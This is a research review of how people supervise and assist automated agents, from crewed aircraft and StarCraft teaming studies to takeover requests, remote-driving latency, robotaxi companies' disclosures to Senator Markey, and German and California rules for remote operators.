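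The experiment compared ten crews with a software pilot, ten with an inexperienced human pilot, and ten whose pilot was an experimenter who knew the job well and exchanged information at the right times. Crews with the software pilot matched those with an inexperienced pilot on overall mission performance but processed individual targets less efficiently. Crews with the expert pilot did best.

Related work by Demir, McNeese and Nancy Cooke traced part of the difference to communication. Crews with a software pilot volunteered and requested less information than all-human crews. Volunteering information matters because teammates do not always know what to ask. A photographer, for example, would not know to ask about an altitude limit that only the navigator has seen. The human members adapted to a pilot that rarely provided information before being asked, and this changed how the whole crew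 communicated.

That software pilot predates modern language models, which converse far more naturally, so its weak language skills are a poor guide to current agents. Agents still need to volunteer the right information at the right moment, and fluent language does not guarantee that they will. A van could answer every question about its route correctly and still fail to mention that the tree has gone. The duty to report in the theory of joint intentions covers this case.

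In the experiments covered by a 2022 review by O'Neill and colleagues, teams that included an agent tended to do worse than all-human teams. Such comparisons are of limited use for deciding whether to automate a fleet, because a company that runs 3,000 driverless cars could not expect an expert human teammate in each car to cost the same as an agent.

### Showing people the team's plan

BDI agents can show a person their actual plan as they carry it out. Evertsz and Thangarajah tested this in *A Framework for Engineering Human/Agent Teaming Systems* (2020), using a task built on the strategy game StarCraft. A messenger had to reach a distant base while four marines guarded it. Software agents controlled three of the marines, and the participant controlled the fourth, on the west side. The participant was a peer of the agents and could not give them orders.

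The difficult part began when two enemies attacked from the east. The marine on the north side went to help, leaving a gap that the participant was supposed to fill by moving north-west. Running east to join the fight was a mistake, because more enemies were about to attack from the north and west.

Sixteen people with a background in computer science took part, eight in each group. All practised the controls and read a description of the task. One group also learned to read diagrams of the team's goals, roles and plans, and during the game saw the current plan with the real roles and positions filled in. The other group read that they were responsible for the west side and had to keep the team in view, but saw no diagrams. If the messenger died, the game restarted after the point of failure, so everyone faced all seven checkpoints.

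| Checkpoint | With live plan | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Keep formation | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Do not go east | 7 | 2 |
| Move north-west to fill the gap | 7 | 0 |
| Fight the attacker from the north | 7 | 0 |
| Return to formation | 6 | 6 |
| Fight the western attacker while following the team | 6 | 0 |
| Fight the attacker from the south-east | 6 | 0 |

Chance is unlikely to explain this result, even though the groups were small. If the diagrams made no difference, the probability that all seven people who filled the gap were in the group with diagrams would be about 1 in 1,400.

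The cause of the improvement is less clear. Participants who saw the plan were told to move north-west, while the other group was not. A plain message reading "move north-west" might have worked as well as the diagram. To show that the diagram itself helps, an experiment would have to give both groups the same instruction and show only one group how it fitted into the team's plan.

The behaviour at the second checkpoint is more revealing, because both groups knew they were responsible for the west. Six of the eight people without diagrams went east anyway. They said in interviews afterwards that the surprise attack seemed to make the original strategy useless. Evertsz and Thangarajah think the live plan prevented this by showing that the team had already taken the attack into account.

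An operator supervising several vans can make a similar mistake. If two vans stop near each other, the operator may redirect a third to help, without knowing that the agents have already reassigned its deliveries. A display of the current plan could prevent that. But the displayed plan in the StarCraft task was always right. If an agent had missed the attack and kept showing an outdated plan, the display might have discouraged people from intervening when they should have. A time stamp on each plan and a list of the events it takes into account would help an operator recognise an outdated plan.

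### One commander and a hundred robots

Operators can become overloaded with very few vehicles. Rebensky and colleagues describe a simulated surveillance study in which one person controlled four vehicles. Workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered, especially when the operator had to communicate. In field trials, however, one person has commanded about a hundred robots.

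*Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes trials from a DARPA programme, held at military training sites built to resemble towns. The commander completed missions with a mixed swarm of air and ground robots, although estimates of the commander's workload often crossed the threshold for overload.

The contrast with four vehicles is understandable because the swarm commander assigned tactics to groups and did not steer or inspect each robot in turn. Fan-out calculations treat every vehicle as needing its own share of attention, but a group that coordinates itself may need hardly more attention with 50 members than with 20. A swarm can also finish its mission after losing a few robots, whereas a robotaxi company has to deal with each stranded vehicle individually because it cannot write off one car in twenty.

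The trial shows that such command is possible but does not establish that it is routine. The commander belonged to the team that had built the system and knew it far better than a newly trained operator would. A commander who is frequently overloaded also has little attention to spare for an emergency.

An operator supervising a swarm has to judge it as a whole, and how well they do so may depend on why they trust it. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* summarises a study by Hussein and colleagues that used a simulated swarm of drones. Participants whose trust came mainly from the swarm's reliability relied on it more, while trust based on transparency led to more correct rejections. A good record can therefore encourage people to use a swarm without helping them notice when it is wrong.

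### What simulators and students can show

In a simulator, researchers can deliberately make the agent wrong, repeat the same mission with different displays, and count every mistake without hurting anyone. These experiments can therefore provide strong evidence about cause and effect within the task. If the same students reject more bad plans when they see the agent's reasons, and the researchers vary the order of the displays, the reasons probably explain the difference.

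The size of the effect is much harder to generalise to a control centre. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 193 students and other local people each completed 120 missions for course credit or 15 Australian dollars an hour, plus a bonus of up to 18 dollars. The mission statements made the task look realistic but did not affect the right answer. Real operators have more training and more to lose. They also have to work out which information matters, whereas the experimenters had already decided this for the participants.

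A second limitation, which Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, is that the Army's transparency experiments tested decisions that did not affect one another. This is a serious weakness for drone missions, where a poor early choice can leave a vehicle without fuel. It matters less for robotaxi operators who answer unrelated requests. In that respect, a student choosing between two plans in the experiment is closer to a robotaxi operator than to the military operator the student was meant to represent.

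Few studies have used people with relevant experience, and those have been small. Barnes, Chen and Hill describe one in which nine people with combat experience in the Israeli army exchanged annotated aerial images with a drone operator. The participants found both updated snapshots and images with fixed landmarks useful. But a human acted as the agent, so the study tested the message format but not whether software could produce the messages.

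Rare errors are the hardest to study. The 131 students in the 2024 experiment completed 26,200 missions. If the agent had given bad advice once in 10,000 missions, there would have been only two or three bad recommendations, far too few to compare displays. Researchers therefore make their agents fail often, which keeps participants alert to failure. But an operator who has approved thousands of safe crossings in a row may check the next one much less carefully.

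## Experiments with drivers and remote operators of a single vehicle

A person who supervises one vehicle has no queue of requests from other vehicles, but may have nothing to do for an hour and then have to act within seconds. Experiments with drivers mostly study this sudden return to the task. Those with remote operators mostly study how well people drive or give instructions when they see the road only on a screen and with a slight delay.

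### Taking back control

When a Level 3 car reaches the edge of its operational design domain, it issues a *takeover request*, usually a sound and a message asking the driver to resume driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) timed 26 drivers in a simulator who either monitored the system or read a magazine until the request came. With no emergency ahead, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were generally slower if they had been reading. The several seconds' notice expected of a Level 3 system under the J3016 standard may be too short for the slowest of these drivers. However, the upper figure reflects how long people take when they feel no pressure to hurry.

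Drivers can take over quickly and still do it badly. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, reviews research on drivers for cars whose software can hold a conversation. Drivers may look back at the road well before they understand the traffic or can steer safely, so first touching the wheel is only a partial sign of readiness. Observations in real traffic support this, since drivers respond to a takeover request with a sequence of actions.

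Suppose a driver takes the wheel two seconds after a takeover request but needs seven seconds from the request to work out which lane is closed. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 140 metres during the five-second gap. An experiment that measured only the time until the driver touched the wheel would record a quick takeover. A louder alarm might get the driver to take the wheel sooner without helping them find the open lane.

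Drivers' opinions of an explanation of the situation are a poor guide to whether it works. In an online experiment, 225 people each saw either one of eight displays with information for a takeover or none. Feng cites this work as a warning that people can rate the information more highly without becoming more aware of their surroundings. The RoboLeader experiments found a similar gap between ratings and decisions.

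### Watching without acting

At Level 2, the driver has to stay ready throughout the trip. Wang and colleagues report that people become bored and distracted when they only supervise, and that they react more slowly as the level of automation rises. Car makers can remind drivers to look at the road and hold the wheel.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested such reminders on a test track. Participants supervised a car that drove itself almost faultlessly for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it. The reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had also received instructions about the system's limits.

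These drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the object. A gaze-tracking camera would have rated them as attentive, so it can detect a driver looking at a phone but not one watching the road and waiting for the car to brake. The test used real cars, so it is stronger evidence than a simulator study, although half an hour is a short time to form an expectation. Someone who has used a system for months without trouble may be even slower to doubt it.

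### Steering together, and losing the help

Haptic shared control keeps the driver physically involved in steering. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which continuous force on the wheel worked better than switching between supervision and manual driving. The force also reduced drivers' workload and how much a second task distracted them.

Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015), in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, had 32 people drive a simulator with steering guidance, some of it always on and some of it active only when the car had strayed half a metre from the lane centre. Both kinds prevented large errors, and continuous guidance kept the car closest to the centre. Towards the end of each drive, the researchers switched the guidance off without warning. Lane-keeping briefly got worse after continuous guidance but not after the occasional kind.

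A short lapse like this is still easier to recover from than the same failure under full automation, where the driver may not be holding the wheel. A steering error is more serious than a silent loss of help. If the agent misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle and steers towards the oncoming lane, the driver has to notice the error and overpower the steering motor.

### Driving through a screen

Remote drivers are usually alert because they steer the whole time. Driving is hard for them because they cannot feel the car move and have to judge distance and speed from camera images.

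The best road data come from Vay. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied 25 newly trained remote drivers on public roads in Las Vegas, each with a safety driver in the car who could take over. The remote drivers covered 14,292 km in daylight and dry weather, on roads with speed limits up to 35 mph (56 km/h). Safety drivers intervened 183 times because of a remote driver's mistake, or about once every 78 km. The count excludes technical failures and other road users' mistakes.

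| Mistake | Share of interventions | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Did not respond properly to other road users or obstacles | 38% | 61% of cases were below 6 mph |
| Began to leave the lane | 22% | 44% of cases were below 6 mph |
| Braked too late for a sign or traffic light | 19% | 77% of cases involved drivers with under 200 km of experience |
| Misjudged a light that was turning red | 8% | 64% of cases were above 19 mph |
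| Other | 13% | – |

In 25 of the 27 cases of late braking by the least experienced drivers, the driver had seen the sign or light on the screen and named it aloud, but then failed to brake properly. These drivers may have lacked the feel of the car slowing down, which tells an ordinary driver whether to press the brake harder.

Practice seems to help a great deal. At speeds above 6 mph, drivers with less than 200 km of experience reacted to a sign or light but braked too late about once every 165 km. More experienced drivers did so once every 1,270 km. Interventions of all kinds fell steeply over the first 400 km and then levelled off. But all 25 drivers contributed data for the first 200 km and only 16 for distances beyond 500 km, so some of the improvement may reflect which drivers continued rather than practice. Safety drivers may also have been quicker to step in with beginners.

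### What the 300 milliseconds measured

Discussions of remote driving often quote 300 milliseconds as the longest acceptable delay. The figure comes from *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019), in which 28 people drove a simulator with delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms, and with a varying delay. The tasks included weaving between pylons, parking and taking a double curve. The researchers measured driving performance and how demanding people found the tasks.

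A delay of 150 ms made no significant difference. At 300 ms, people drove clearly worse, especially around the pylons, though they often coped in simple or slow tasks. A varying delay did not consistently worsen their driving. The experiment did not establish 300 ms as a limit, because it was just the higher of two values tested and performance could have begun to fall anywhere above 150 ms.

Later work narrows the range a little. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) describes an earlier highway simulation in which performance held up at a delay of 150 ms and fell significantly at 250 ms. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a small mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate between 200 and 300 ms. The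 agreement is encouraging because the vehicles and tasks were so different.

Musicant and colleagues also had 29 students drive through a simulated town with delays of 50 and 150 ms. Completion times and workload hardly differed. They conclude that a moderate delay does not impair safety, but they recorded too few crashes to establish this. There were none at 50 ms and three in each of the two conditions with 150 ms. The difference could easily be chance, but the experiment could also easily have missed a real increase.

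A reported delay may be the total delay or only the part that the experimenters added. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, measured the time from turning the wheel to seeing the result on the screen. Their simulator had a delay of 413 ms before they added any, so the total delay in their "300 ms" condition was about 713 ms. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 10 metres in that time.

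Real vehicles have similar hidden delays. The test vehicle in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) took up to 750 ms to carry out a steering command. Much of this delay came from the steering system, so a faster network would not reduce that part. The researchers considered the vehicle safe only below 20 km/h. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), commands took about 100 ms to reach the vehicle over a real wireless network, and the return path took 300 ms.

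In an experiment with 25 people, Trautmannsheimer and colleagues found that the longer delay led to more steering corrections but did not significantly change speed. Crashes were 2.3 times as frequent with the longer delay, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 7.6 times. They suggest monitoring operators' heart rates to detect overload early, because heart rate rose by about 12 beats a minute with the longer delay when video quality was poor. But they also report longer gaps between heartbeats in the same condition, which would mean a slower heart rate. These two results contradict each other, so the suggestion needs better evidence.

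A *predictive display* compensates for delay by showing where the vehicle should be by now. According to Musicant and colleagues, a simulation by Brudnak found that a 500 ms delay reduced speed by 30%, and that a predictive display cut this loss to 9%. In their own experiment with a 150 ms delay, the display had no overall benefit. At one left turn, peak braking with the display was more than twice as hard as with a 50 ms delay and no display. The predicted position depends on speed, so the marker vanished whenever the car stopped and reappeared as it pulled away, which may have startled people.

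### Simulators compared with roads

Simulator and road studies both show that people can adapt to some delay. *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter* (2018) describes a test in which people drove real cars through a slalom while wearing headsets that delayed their view. They compensated by changing how they drove.

The evidence on low speed is less consistent. Simulator drivers often tolerated a 300 ms delay in slow tasks, but many of the mistakes in Las Vegas happened below 6 mph, so a low speed limit does not make remote driving easy. The results differ partly because slow driving in a simulator may mean parking in an empty space, while in a city it often means turning at a junction with other people around. Vay's drivers also averaged only 13 mph, so they spent a lot of time at low speeds, and Hans and Adamy do not report mistakes per hour at each speed.

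Simulator experiments probably exaggerate some risks and understate others. The students in Musicant and colleagues' experiment had about six minutes of practice, while Vay's drivers were still improving after 300 km, so results from beginners may overstate the risks for professionals. But most simulators hold the delay constant, whereas measurements over about 5,200 km of driving showed that mobile networks vary too much to support remote driving everywhere at all times.

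### Giving commands instead of steering

An operator who gives instructions and leaves the steering to the agent should be less affected by delay, but there is little direct evidence for this. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) found only one comparison between direct steering and sending the vehicle a complete trajectory. In that simulation, sending trajectories worked better with delay and on slippery roads but took longer. Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2024), in *Trajectory Guidance*, showed on a test track that prototype vehicles with passengers on board could follow an operator's path around a mock construction site. This shows that the method can work, but not that it is better than direct steering.

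There is more evidence on how the vehicle should ask for a path. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), 23 people used a mouse to guide simulated vehicles through roadworks by drawing the path, clicking waypoints, or choosing among paths that the vehicle suggested. Up to four vehicles needed help at once.

| Operator's task | Workload (20-point scale, lower is better) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
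| Draw a path | 9.7 | 58 |
| Click waypoints | 8.0 | 65 |
| Choose a suggested path | 6.1 | 82 |

Choosing a path also led to fewer missed requests than drawing one, and drawing became much harder to manage when four vehicles were waiting. For the van at the fallen tree, offering the operator two paths should therefore work better than asking the operator to draw one.

The experiment's conditions favoured the suggested paths, though. A suitable path was always among them, and there was no delay. One measure of quality was the distance from the centre of a lane, which favours suggested paths that follow the lanes. A harder test would be to have the vehicle offer three bad paths, since the operator might pick the least bad one instead of rejecting them all. *Introducing ROADS* sensibly recommends suggested paths as the default, with waypoints as a fallback.

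Some experienced operators also want manual controls as a fallback. In *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), 14 teleoperation experts tried a prototype with commands such as "bypass from left" and "progress slowly". All but one considered commands a realistic and desirable way to control an automated vehicle, but four preferred a steering wheel and pedals for merging at a busy junction. One wanted to be able to swerve if a motorcycle appeared.

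The wording of commands also caused confusion. Several experts did not know what "progress slowly" would do, and one asked whether the vehicle would creep forward a fixed distance and then stop. If an operator expects the vehicle to move two metres and it moves ten, it is not predictable even though it obeyed the command. Drawing the stopping point on the video would solve this. The prototype was a set of click-through still images, so the experts could not judge the speed of other traffic, and their preferences do not show which method is faster or safer.

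### When the agent starts a conversation

A car with a language model can ask its driver questions as well as sound an alarm. In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The car uses this behaviour to judge the driver, but its request has also changed the behaviour. The glance may show understanding, or the driver may only have done as the car asked. The reply may express confidence in the car more than readiness to drive it.

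Asking also takes time and gives the driver something to think about besides the road. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h and is 15 seconds from the roadworks. Its question, "Can you see which lane is open?", takes 2 seconds to say, the driver answers 4 seconds later, and the software needs 1.5 seconds to process the answer. The exchange has used half the available time, and the car has covered more than 200 metres. If the answer is "I think so" and stopping would take 6 seconds, only 1.5 seconds remain before the car must start braking.

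Research on what users like gives little guidance here. In *The Importance of Timing* (Sogemeier, Forster and colleagues, 2024), six experts rated a voice assistant in a driving simulator. They liked a response delay of 1.5 seconds best, and the results suggested that delays should be no longer than 5 seconds to keep drivers satisfied. But two 5-second delays would use up 10 of the 15 seconds before the roadworks.

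The car's phrasing matters because each sentence also tells the driver who is responsible for what. "Please look ahead" asks the driver to prepare, while "you can continue reading" implies that the car will manage alone. Feng warns that if software rewords these messages, it may accidentally change how certain they sound or what they permit the driver to do. Fixed wording for the few sentences that transfer responsibility would avoid this, and the car could still vary its wording when answering other questions.

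Few experiments have tested such conversations. Feng cites a 2026 test-track study by Cockram and colleagues in which talking with a language model changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared. It is unclear whether it also made them better at taking over. In another experiment, passengers negotiated with an automated vehicle that refused to speed. Some rated the system favourably while trying to get round its refusal, so a pleasant conversation is weak evidence that people will rely on the car appropriately.

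The rest of Feng's argument consists of proposals, mainly that software should plan the conversation and the driving together. Before asking a question, the car would determine what the question is meant to find out, how long it can wait, and what it will do if the answer is unclear or never comes. It would ask only if the answer is likely to be worth the time and attention. At the roadworks, it might slow down before speaking, or skip the question and stop. Feng wants researchers to compare this design with one that plans speech and driving separately, and to include drivers who misunderstand, say nothing or grab the wheel too early.

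## What companies disclose and laws require about remote operators

Remote operators already support commercial fleets, but most public information about their work comes from the companies that run the vehicles. On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven had replied by 26 March. His office also sent follow-up questions and published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

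### One request from a Waymo car

A Waymo car contacts an operator when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more information might help, even if it could confidently carry on alone. Waymo describes an exchange that goes roughly like this:

1. The car sends a question, and software assigns it to a free operator who holds the certificate for that type of question. The operator may have to check whether the cabin is clean, for example, or suggest a path around an obstacle.
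2. The car's agent goes on performing the whole dynamic driving task while it waits.
3. In the vast majority of cases, the agent settles the question before the operator answers.
4. Otherwise, the operator reviews the scene and sends advice. The average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds".
5. The agent checks the advice against current conditions, then follows it, rejects it or waits.
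6. The operator returns to a shared pool until another car needs help.

In a video Waymo published in 2024, a car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. When the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the operator suggests rejoining the road, and the car does so. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, this is critical help, because the agent pursues the operator's aim but changes the plan.

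Waymo also has a tool that comes closer to remote driving. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained operator can prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph (3 km/h), with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Under Shi and colleagues' test, this counts as assistance if the car's planning software processes the prompt and as driving if the prompt goes straight to the controls, but Waymo does not explain which happens.

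### Seven companies compared

The table combines the companies' letters with the delays some of them later reported to Markey's staff. Latency here is the time a message takes to travel between vehicle and operator, not including the operator's thinking time.

| Company | Who starts the exchange | May the operator drive? | May the agent refuse? | Reported latency | Where operators work | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
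| Waymo | Vehicle | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Yes | Median one way: 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | About 9 hours |
| Tesla | Vehicle or passenger | Yes, as a last resort: takes over at 2 mph or less, drives at up to 10 mph | Must grant access for driving; unclear for advice | Not given | Austin, Palo Alto | 7.5 hours of active work, plus breaks |
| Zoox | Vehicle | No | Yes | Worst case 333 ms | Several US centres | Not given |
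| Aurora | Vehicle | No | Yes | Not given | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Unclear | No | Yes | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Ann Arbor | About 8 hours, with 7 of active work |
| Nuro | Vehicle | No | Yes | One way 200 ms | US | Not given |
| Motional | Usually the vehicle | No | Yes | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Las Vegas | Not given |

Apart from Waymo's 2 mph tool, Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets operators take direct control of a vehicle, and it does so only in rare cases. Operators first try other commands, such as a new route or a short nudge forwards or backwards. If these fail, they can drive the car remotely instead of waiting for someone to reach it on foot. Tesla gives 2 mph as the limit for taking over, but its safety requirements also include a stationary start, so it is unclear whether an operator can take over a car that is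 still moving.

Aurora argues against remote driving. Its trucks accept no remote commands for steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder who broke into the system could not drive one either. However, a truck that cannot move by itself has to wait for someone to fetch it. Tesla's 10 mph (16 km/h) limit on remote driving reduces the harm that a mistake or an intruder could cause, although low speed has not prevented collisions.

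The companies' vocabulary makes comparison harder. Motional told Markey that it has no "remote assistance operators", only "remote vehicle assistance", but the staff who provide it do the same job, approving the vehicle's plans or suggesting other paths. May Mobility says its staff approve choices that the vehicle proposes, but it also mentions how often its team "initiates sessions", so it is unclear whether the staff or the vehicle starts a session.

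Working conditions differ more between companies than the rules on control do. May Mobility's operators take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days in a row. None of the companies gives error rates by hour of the shift, so readers cannot tell from the letters whether the longer shifts lead to more mistakes. Waymo withdraws an operator's certificate immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. That removes a struggling operator quickly, but it could discourage people from reporting mistakes that do not appear in the logs. Aurora promises not to punish staff who report fatigue or safety concerns.

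### How often operators intervene

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that none of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles request help, or how often an operator's answer changes what a vehicle does. The office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy.

The number of answers operators give also matters for safety, because any answer can be wrong. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerous. Waymo provides about 400,000 trips a week, so its operators would give about 40 dangerous answers a week if they answered once per trip, and fewer than one if they answered once every 50 trips. Without knowing the number of answers, outsiders cannot tell how much safety depends on the vehicle's ability to reject bad ones.

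The companies give several reasons for withholding the figure. Waymo says it would show competitors how its engineering is progressing and how it plans to grow, and Nuro says detailed answers could create security weaknesses. Waymo also says the raw number of requests is a poor measure because its cars resolve most of them without human help. May Mobility says its rate keeps changing as the technology improves, and that companies have no standard way of counting sessions, so comparisons could mislead.

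These are good objections to publishing a single total. If a car sends 100 questions and resolves 90 of them itself, the total makes it look ten times as dependent on operators as it is. A car that requests confirmation when its confidence is already fairly high will also look worse than one that sends questions only when it is stuck. Companies might then improve their score by making vehicles send fewer questions, even in situations where they should send them. But these objections do not apply to a fuller set of figures, such as how many questions a company's vehicles sent per million miles, how many answers arrived before the vehicles had resolved the question themselves, how many of those answers changed the plan, and how many the vehicles rejected.

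Waymo's published figures put an upper limit on how often remote operators can help. About 70 operators on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly trips, that is about 106 seconds of operator time per trip, including time spent waiting for requests and dealing with collisions. If an answer takes 20 seconds, operators could give at most about five per trip. If they spend only a tenth of their time answering, they give about one for every two trips. The undisclosed rate could therefore fall anywhere in a wide range, but Waymo has too few operators for a person to be driving every car remotely.

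Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share had fallen to about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its vehicles have become better at getting round such obstacles, but they may not need less help overall. Out of every 100 interactions in 2022, about 10 had other causes. If that number stayed constant, the total would have fallen from 100 to about 11. But if other problems multiplied as the company tried harder routes, the total could be as high as before.

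### Distance, delay and driving licences

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with operators abroad. About half of its operators work in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence and training in US road rules. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers the use of overseas operators an unnecessary risk because road rules differ between countries and a foreign licence does not test knowledge of US rules. Waymo's training may teach them those rules well enough, but a US licence would be easier for outsiders to check. A licence is also only a rough measure of skill at a job that involves no driving. Motional employs a few operators who cannot obtain one because of a physical disability.

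Waymo and Markey's office also disagree about distance. Waymo says that the route through the network matters much more than physical distance, and that its two US centres have the same latency although they are over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that Waymo's own latency is two-thirds higher, or 100 milliseconds more, for operators abroad. Both points are correct. Light takes at least 60 milliseconds to travel 12,000 km through optical fibre, so an ocean crossing could account for much of the difference, while the distance between two American cities adds little.

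For remote assistance, though, that difference is small compared with the time an operator needs to think. Suppose an operator takes five seconds to review a scene and answer, while a cyclist approaches at 5 metres per second. Sending messages to a US operator and back adds 0.3 seconds, so the cyclist travels 26.5 metres before the advice arrives. With an operator abroad, the added delay is 0.5 seconds and the distance is 27.5 metres. Moving the operator to Arizona would shorten that distance by one metre, and the vehicle would still have to check the scene again.

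Markey's office cites a simulator experiment by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote *driving* dangerous. The office acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. Its concern about missing latency figures is most justified for Tesla, which gave none even though its operators may drive.

The reported figures are also hard to compare because some are medians, some are worst cases and some are ranges. Zoox's worst case of 333 milliseconds is longer than May Mobility's 100 to 140 milliseconds, but shorter than May Mobility's worst case of 500.

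The office also notes that several companies' vehicles pull over when they lose their connection, and takes this as evidence that the vehicles depend on timely help to get through dangerous situations. But a vehicle that can stop safely by itself does not need an operator to avoid a crash, though it may need one to finish its trip. The office is right that this argument assumes the vehicle can always find a safe place to stop, and the letters contain no data on how often vehicles fail to find one.

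Senator Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance and said he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

The letters are fairly good evidence about matters that a company knows exactly and others can check, such as where its operators work. They are also credible when a company admits something awkward. Tesla, for example, had little to gain from telling a critical senator that its operators can drive its cars.

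Companies' disclosures are much weaker evidence about how well a safeguard works. Markey's office reports that every company assured it that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, writes that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". But a vehicle can check advice only against its own interpretation of the scene, and if it asks for help because it cannot interpret the scene, it may not recognise a wrong answer. It can still see whether a car is in the suggested path, but if it asked whether a police officer's wave meant "go" or "stop", it is much less able to tell whether the answer is right. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an operator gave it a wrong answer.

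Letting a vehicle refuse a remote operator's guidance protects well against collisions with things the vehicle can detect, but poorly against mistakes about what a situation means. A company could measure both kinds of protection by giving its software wrong answers in simulation and reporting how many it rejected. Waymo says it tests the refusal of unsafe paths before each software release, but it does not publish the results.

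The companies also gave little information about past failures. Markey asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said there were none. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential, and Zoox referred to its crash reports to NHTSA. Aurora repeated that its operators only advise, which does not answer the question, since bad advice can contribute to a crash.

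In 2025, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance, spending several days at one of Waymo's centres. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that it followed the industry's 2023 best practice and that its operators assisted the cars rather than driving them.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group within SAE, publishes a best practice for remote assistance. In this document, the operator gives information or advice, and the automated driving system alone decides how to carry it out safely. It also covers training and how an operator should respond to an event. Aurora says that it led the work on these definitions and that it follows them. The document is voluntary, and companies that use remote assistance helped write it. An audit against it can establish whether a company follows the procedures, but not how often its operators are wrong.

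### Germany's technical supervisor

German law requires the same division of authority. Under the Road Traffic Act, which Germany amended for this purpose in 2021, every Level 4 vehicle in regular service needs a *technical supervisor*, who must be a person, not a company or program. As with the fallen tree, the supervisor approves or suggests manoeuvres, and the vehicle may reject them.

According to Shi and colleagues, the supervisor can also switch off the automated system, must evaluate the vehicle's reports about its own condition, and must help secure a vehicle that has stopped in a minimal risk condition. Supervisors need not watch vehicles continuously. A 2022 ordinance adds that before a vehicle leaves a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what caused the stop and whether it was necessary, and record the result. These records should provide useful evidence about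 unnecessary stops, but investigating takes time, so a supervisor with several stopped vans would work through them more slowly.

A separate five-year ordinance has also allowed remote driving on German public roads since December 2025. A company could therefore use both remote driving and technical supervision, but under different rules. The technical supervisor's input must go to the vehicle's perception or planning software, because a vehicle cannot check and refuse a command that goes straight to the brakes or steering.

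### California's remote drivers and assistants

California adopted its first detailed rules for remote assistants on 28 April 2026. Some took effect at once and others in stages, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The regulations define remote driving and remote assistance much as the SAE does, and set stricter conditions for remote driving than for remote assistance. The table shows the conditions in the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

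| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Personal permit from the DMV | None, but the company must keep a list of assistants |
| Driving licence | Valid for the past three years, with limits on past violations and crashes | Valid licence |
| Training | Certificate for each driving task | Certificate for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk | No specific rule |
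| Working hours | Federal or state truck-driver limits for heavy vehicles | No specific rule |
| Stopping the vehicle | Must be able to immobilise it | Must be able to immobilise it |

The assistants in the last row have more authority than the word "advice" suggests, because they must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. Ordering a vehicle to stop is usually safe, but not on a railway crossing.

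California's section on remote assistants, unlike German law, does not require the vehicle to check each piece of advice. The rules also differ on exceptions to traffic law. In Germany, the van at the fallen tree needs its supervisor's approval before it crosses the solid line. In California, a driverless test vehicle must be designed to obey traffic law except when breaking a rule is necessary for someone's safety, and this exception does not require a remote assistant's approval.

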